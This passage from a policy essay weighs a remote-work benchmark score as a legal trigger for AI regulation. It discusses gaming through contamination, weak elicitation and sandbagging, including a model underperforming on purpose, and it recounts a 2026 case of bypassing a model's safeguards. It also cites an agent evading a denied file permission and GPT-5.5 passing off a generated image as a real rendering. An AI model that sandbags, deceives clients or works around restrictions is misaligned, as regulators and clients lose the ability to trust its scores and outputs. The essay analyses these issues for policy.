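These problems could arise without bad faith because the code was public, developers train on public code, and careful experts missed faults that took several more rounds of review to find. A statute that named SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would have needed an amendment by early 2026. Legislators should let an agency choose the tasks and write into the law only the rules for choosing, checking and replacing them.

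OpenAI recommends that experts write test tasks privately, and that anyone who publishes tasks protect them with passwords and canary strings. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to filter test material out of their training data. It works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the task without it. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it still found some contamination, but in fewer and milder cases.

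### What platform records can show

A regulator could skip the test and look at what AI systems do in the market. Platform records could show how many contracts an AI-run account completed, how often clients paid, asked for a refund or came back, and how much they paid. Because these records reflect the decisions of actual clients, a panel of judges would not have to estimate what a reasonable client would accept.

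These records exist only after release, so they can't support duties that must begin earlier. They are also hard to interpret. Suppose an AI-run account bids only for logo and sound-editing jobs, which make up 5% of posts, and clients accept 90% of its work. If the system fails at everything else, it would complete only 4.5% of a representative sample. The account may also win jobs by charging $20 where a freelancer charges $200, and clients are likely to expect less at that price.

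Human help makes the records even harder to interpret. Platforms such as Upwork verify their freelancers' accounts, which shows who holds an account but not who or what does the work. A freelancer who corrects an AI system's draft leaves the same record as one who writes every word. Requiring freelancers to disclose AI use would help only a little, because those who expected clients to pay less for AI-assisted work would have a reason not to disclose it, and a platform can't reliably detect AI use from the finished file.

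Existing powers to demand data would give a regulator only some of what it needs. EU rules already make platforms report sellers' earnings to tax authorities, but those reports don't separate human work from AI work. The data-access rules in the Digital Services Act cover only the largest platforms, so they probably exclude specialist freelance sites. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing, but this power is better suited to occasional studies than to regular counts. A remote-work law would need its own reporting duty, perhaps limited to totals by category to keep clients' files private.

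An agency could get a better answer by running a trial in which volunteer clients post jobs as usual, knowing that an AI system might do the work but not which jobs it had done. If a client rejected the AI's version, the agency would pay a freelancer to do the job. If the AI did 240 jobs at the Index's average price and clients rejected 60% of them, the replacements would cost about $91,000. Volunteers may not be typical clients, and they might inspect the work more suspiciously than usual, but they would be judging work they had a real use for.

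Platform records are best used to decide when to test. A statute might, for example, require the agency to test a model within 60 days after accounts running on it complete 1,000 contracts in a quarter across at least five categories. The records would then only have to show that the model is in heavy use, which they do fairly well.

### When a high score brings duties

SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful measure at a time when developers wanted high scores, but a remote-work trigger would give a company a reason to score low on the government's test.

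Training a model to do well on the test would usually bring legal duties sooner, because it raises the score that triggers them. If a company trains its model on thousands of freelance projects and the model learns to do the work, the higher score is accurate and the law should apply. If the model learns only what pleases the judges, the score overstates its ability. The remedy is to add unfamiliar kinds of project each year and check whether the model still performs well.

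A company could also avoid training its model for certain kinds of work. If X were 15% of 240 projects, the law would apply to models that pass at least 36, so a model that passes 40 would need to fail only five of those to be exempt. Its developer might neglect floor plans and music, which bring in little revenue, and keep improving the model at software. An agency could counter this with a second trigger, such as a high score in any three categories. Neglecting a few fields would then be less effective, but the law would also cover some specialised systems that legislators might prefer to leave alone.

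Contamination also raises scores, so a company that fears the duties has a reason to keep test tasks out of its training data. But a company whose model scores high can also claim in its defence that the model had seen the answers. The agency can check this claim by testing the model on new projects of similar difficulty. With 240 old projects and 240 new ones, and a score near 40%, the gap would have to be almost nine percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. With 2,400 of each, a gap of three points would be enough, which is another reason to build a large bank of projects.

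When developers test their own models, the easiest way to lower a score is weak elicitation. A company can choose a small budget, an old scaffold and no second agent to check the work, and still report the result truthfully. The agency could run the test itself, or set a minimum budget and require the company to use the best set-up it sells or uses internally. It could also pay outsiders who get a much higher score from the same model. These measures all depend on someone being nearly as skilled with the model as its developer, which is least likely just after training, when the score matters most.

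Companies can also release a model in narrower forms. Suppose a model can complete 40% of the task bank, but its developer sells it as a coding assistant, a design tool and an office helper, each of which refuses work outside its field. If none completes more than 14%, a law that tests products at X = 15% covers none of them, although a customer could buy all three. The law would cover the model if it tested the underlying model without these restrictions, and the US centre's access to models with reduced safeguards shows that developers will sometimes agree to this. A narrow release may still be safer than a general one, so a law could reduce the duties that protect customers for such releases and keep those that protect the model from theft.

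A developer, or even the model itself, might also underperform on purpose, and no single test can reliably rule this out.

The best general check is still to compare the official score with the results a developer advertises. Regulators could strengthen it by also requiring developers to hand over every work-related score from their internal tests. Platform records would add a source that the developer doesn't control. This check fails when a developer keeps its strongest model for its own use, because there are no advertised results or work for clients to compare with the official score. A statute meant to cover such models has to require testing before internal use as well as before release.

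## Whether skill at remote work tracks the risks that regulation addresses

Even an accurate test score shows only how much paid work an AI system can do. Whether that is a good reason to regulate the system depends on which harm the law should prevent.

According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 divides the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse includes help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. Systemic risks include mass job loss. A legislature might want a remote-work trigger to address any of these risks. In each case, the trigger can miss a system that scores below X but causes the harm, or raise a false alarm about one that scores above X but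 adds little harm.

| Purpose | Example of a miss | Example of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | An expert hacker that can't draw a floor plan | A design tool that makes logos, sound effects and web pages |
| Preventing loss of control | A system that speeds up AI research but fails most freelance projects | A system that does many set tasks well but can't plan work of its own |
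| Managing job loss | An assistant that finishes no project alone but lets one translator do the work of three | A system that could do the work but has few customers |

Lowering X reduces misses but increases false alarms. The score is a useful proxy for a given purpose only if some value of X keeps both rare.

### The argument from general ability

The best case for the proxy comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who argue that an AI that did all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general skills that people have, and could take on new jobs as they appeared. Overfitting here means learning the particular test tasks instead of the skills behind them. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people retrained for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers are trying to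 automate intelligence itself.

Some AI-safety researchers define transformative AI in similar terms, as a drop-in replacement for people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Such a system could help build its successors. It would presumably also know much of what a hacker or a biologist knows, so one benchmark score would indicate several dangers at once.

This part of the argument seems sound, though much depends on the words "without overfitting". A system could hardly complete nearly every project in a fresh task bank, including kinds of work its developer had never seen in the test, without having general skills.

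The inference from skill at remote work to skill at AI research is weaker. Most AI researchers do work remotely in the relevant sense, since they write code, run experiments on distant computers and write up the results. But the definition of transformative AI lists AI research among the jobs, which assumes the connection rather than providing evidence for it. The Remote Labor Index also uses freelance projects that are already defined, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a system can decide which of twenty possible experiments is worth a million dollars of computing.

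The argument is also about a system that can do all remote work, whereas a legislature would probably set X far below 100%. Suppose one system completes 40% of a task bank by passing the software, data and report-writing projects, and another gets the same score by passing the illustration, music and animation projects. The first is probably much closer to doing AI research, but a law based only on the total score would treat them alike.

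Finally, even if every system that can do all remote work is dangerous, some dangerous systems may do very little of it. A low score therefore offers little reassurance, even though a high score is a reason for caution. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, Anthropic describes its Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which completed only 15.8% of the Index's projects.

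### Misuse and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to let foreign nationals anywhere use either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government allowed some US organizations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

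Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

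Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest explanation on the record when he testified before a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the department's AI testing centre was responsible for analysing such risks, and that the order had not needed a review by other agencies.

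The link to hacking comes mostly from Anthropic and from what the administration told the press. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. In the administration's version, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns about such bypasses and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". In these accounts, neither Anthropic nor the administration mentioned how much ordinary work the models could do.

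The order interrupted Fable 5's run on the Index, so the government had no final score to consult. With X at 20, a remote-work trigger would not have covered a model that the government considered too risky for foreign users.

A supporter of the trigger could reply that 20% was the wrong level. Fable 5 had the highest score in the Center for AI Safety's July results, and setting X at 10 would have singled it out, as the government did. But nobody had grounds to choose 10 in advance. The previous record was 4.17%, and completing a tenth of freelance projects doesn't correspond to any level of hacking skill. One case is also weak evidence of how often the trigger would miss. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month, but the July results contain no score for that model.

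The government may also have overreacted. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, the less capable Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the finding, but the government did lift the controls after the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in over 99% of cases. If the vulnerabilities were as minor as Anthropic says, a 20% threshold gave the right result that June by luck.

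The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 matters more for regulation than whether the government was right. The two share an underlying model, so they would probably score about the same on logos, spreadsheets and floor plans. Yet the company judged Fable 5 fit for the general public and Mythos 5 fit only for a few partners, and officials seem to have worried that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would turn it into something like Mythos 5. A remote-work score gives almost no information about those safeguards.

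What to test also depends on which risk a law addresses. Anthropic ran the models in its *Claude Fable 5.2* comparison with safeguards on unless it noted otherwise. Those scores suit a law about work lost to AI, but a law about misuse should use scores measured without safeguards, because attackers will try to remove them and a stolen model may not have them.

### High scores without much danger

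The projects that AI completed first on the Index, such as sound effects, logos and interactive web charts, were mostly harmless. Mazeika and colleagues attribute such successes to current models' existing strengths in areas such as text processing and image creation.

Suppose a start-up combines an image generator, an audio tool and a small coding model into a service for marketing departments. If marketing projects make up a quarter of the task bank and the service completes 80% of them but no others, it scores 20% overall. It would then be covered by a law that did not cover Fable 5, even though it can't find a software vulnerability or help anyone culture a virus. Some of its abilities could be used for fraud, such as fake advertisements and cloned voices, but a legislature would not write a catastrophic-risk law to address that kind of harm.

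The harm from this mistake depends on the duties the regulation imposes. Sending the regulator a two-page notice would take the start-up an afternoon, but having to guard its model against foreign intelligence services could force it to close. Requiring systems to pass a minimum share of projects in several categories would exclude most products like this one, though it would also make it easier for a dangerous specialized system to avoid regulation.

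### Loss of control and AI research

A remote-work test is more relevant to loss of control than to misuse, because it requires the system to work alone. A system that can't work alone reliably would struggle to escape its developer's supervision or to support itself after escaping.

But the score measures ability, and controlling a system also depends on what it tends to do. Suppose two systems both complete 40% of projects. When denied permission to open a file, one stops and reports the problem, while the other looks for a way around the restriction, which is more worrying. Testers could collect some evidence about this with little extra work by having judges record every case in which an agent misled the client, such as when GPT-5.5 submitted an image-generated bathroom in place of a real rendering.

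Automated AI research is the other route to losing control. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, models may advance faster than people can test and correct them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of how much AI speeds up such work. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

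The automation rate on the Index rose by a factor of 3.8 between the same two models. Fable 5 scored well ahead on both measures, which mildly supports the proxy. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helps a person compared with having no AI.

A remote-work trigger counts only projects that an AI system finishes alone, so it would overlook what people and AI can do together, which METR measured in the pilot. If all of a laboratory's work went 1.8 times as fast, the laboratory would do a year's research in under seven months, even if its model still failed five out of six freelance projects. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers also spend time waiting for training runs.

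Other evidence suggests that AI systems' technical ability is more advanced than their Index scores indicate. During early testing of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change across a codebase of 50 million lines. According to Anthropic, this took a day and would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Hinchcliffe notes that Fable 5.2, which completes 41.3% of the Index's projects, solved two problems in theoretical physics. He adds that a system of roughly 1,000 agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it rewrote a known proof so that a computer can check it. Developers have good reason to improve AI systems at coding and mathematics before interior design, since those skills speed up the developers' own research and are easier to score.

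But other evidence suggests that doing a researcher's entire job may be about as hard for AI as doing most freelance projects, while speeding up the researcher is much easier. The tasks that Hong and colleagues took from Epoch AI's own work include planning research projects, and no model that Epoch has tested meets its standard for an employee. In an earlier experiment, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI, which failed every task.

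A speed-up in research probably matters to a regulator before skill at freelance work does. If a model made a laboratory's researchers five times as productive, foreign governments would want to steal it and outsiders would struggle to follow the laboratory's progress, whether or not the model was good at freelance work such as bathroom design. In that case, a trigger set close to human performance on freelance work would require strong security only after the laboratory needed it.

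### Adding danger tests and changing the mix of tasks

One way to address these problems is to combine the work score with tests for specific dangers. If the law applies to any system that crosses the threshold on either test, a hacking test would cover Mythos 5 whatever its work score, but if a system has to cross both, a 20% work threshold would still exclude it.

Regulators could instead use the work score to decide which systems take the danger tests, though a compute threshold can do that earlier and at far lower cost. The work score might also reveal a general jump in ability that no danger test was designed to detect. That is useful, but for misuse it hardly justifies building a task bank of thousands of projects.

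Safeguards need a separate test. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a safeguard bypass is. The rating depends on how much more an attacker can do with the bypass than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could adapt this scale but shouldn't let companies score bypasses of their own products.

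Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it, so that every developer would know where the threshold is. If the concern is cyberattacks, those parameters would have to describe skill at hacking, and the share of freelance projects an AI system can complete couldn't replace them.

To address loss of control, the tester could give more weight to software and research. Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and 17.92% on the Index, so an equal blend of the two would give it 58.5%. Changing the weights this way would reduce the number of systems that speed up research but fall outside the law. It would also remove the main attractions of a remote-work test, because the mix of tasks would no longer reflect what clients buy and the software half of the score would have almost no room left to rise.

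A timed research task like METR's seems better for this purpose because it measures the speed-up directly. Paying 40 participants an assumed $100 an hour for eight hours each would cost $32,000, less than one test on 240 freelance projects. The regulator would need several such tasks and a group working without AI, and would have to repeat the test for each new model.

### Ability and adoption

The score best suits a law about job loss, because such a law covers the same work that the test measures. But before a system that can do a job replaces a worker, the client has to find out that it can do the job, trust it with the files, and learn to write a brief for it.

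The Index and the job market have moved very differently so far. The top automation rate reached 41.3% in November 2026. That month, US unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest level since January 2025, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. However, payroll employment shrank by 6,000, and Berger warns against reading much into one report. Losses among translators or illustrators could easily be too small to show up in a national rate, but there is no sign yet of the disruption one might expect from a score of 41.3%.

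Surveys of employers show similar results. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes a working paper in which 78% of firms use AI but executives report almost no net effect on employment over the past three years. They estimate that AI has raised labour productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, and expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Orrell also cites World Bank figures that 23.4% of formal firms in India use AI, compared with 42.7% of firms in the US. Skills, electricity and broadband all affect how quickly AI spreads. An automation rate is the same in both countries, but automation may affect workers in one country years later than in the other.

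Hong and colleagues offer other reasons why benchmark scores rise faster than economic effects. Many benchmarks compare new AI with old AI instead of with people, many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The Index largely avoids the first two problems, since human judges compare each deliverable with a professional's. Slow adoption and the kinds of work the Index excludes therefore probably explain more of the gap between its scores and economic effects.

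One result favours a test of agents over a general measure of AI use. Tsyvinski linked exposure to AI agents with slower growth in job postings, but found no significant relation for general AI use after accounting for exposure to agents. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in postings over six months. A legislature worried about jobs is therefore probably right to look at what agents can finish alone, although a missing job advert is much milder than a dismissal.

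### Using the score in economic policy

The Center for AI Safety has put the Index alongside figures for actual job cuts. In *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), the Center describes a tool that uses the job cuts attributed to AI and the average salary of the affected workers to estimate the wages lost per person in each US state. The Center cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 0.07% of the 148 million US jobs in OpenAI's study of occupations.

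The Center uses the automation rate as background, to show where automation may be heading, and does not list it as an input. The dashboard therefore measures something different from the Index, and has its own faults. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stay quiet about cuts that AI caused. The dashboard also largely misses freelancers, because a client who stops posting jobs on Upwork doesn't announce layoffs.

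The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and workers who find another job. Re-employment alone can greatly change the figure. For example, a software engineer who earns $90,000, is out of work for four months and then finds a job at $81,000 loses $36,000 in the first year, well short of the full $90,000 salary.

A government that wanted to tie benefits to automation could use a work score to decide when to prepare and a measure of lost income to decide when to pay. US unemployment insurance already has a trigger of the second kind, which offers extra weeks of benefits in a state when unemployment there passes set levels. Under a similar rule, an agency might start planning retraining for an occupation once AI could complete 40% of its projects, but pay benefits only after demand for that occupation had fallen by, say, 5% relative to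 less exposed work. Translators on Upwork would already qualify, based on the UCLA study's estimate of a 7% fall.

The score would give the agency time to prepare, and waiting for demand to fall would keep it from paying for losses that never came. But a rule for each occupation would need a larger test. The Index has about ten projects per category, so a score of 40% in one category has a margin of error of roughly 30 points. A test with 2,400 projects would cut that margin to about nine points.

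The score is a poor basis for a tax. Two companies whose models could each do 40% of freelance projects would owe the same amount, even if one had few customers and the other's model had replaced thousands of freelancers. Both would also have a reason to score low. A tax on revenue from the work AI systems actually do would track displacement more closely, though tax authorities would still have to distinguish AI systems that replace freelancers from those that freelancers use.
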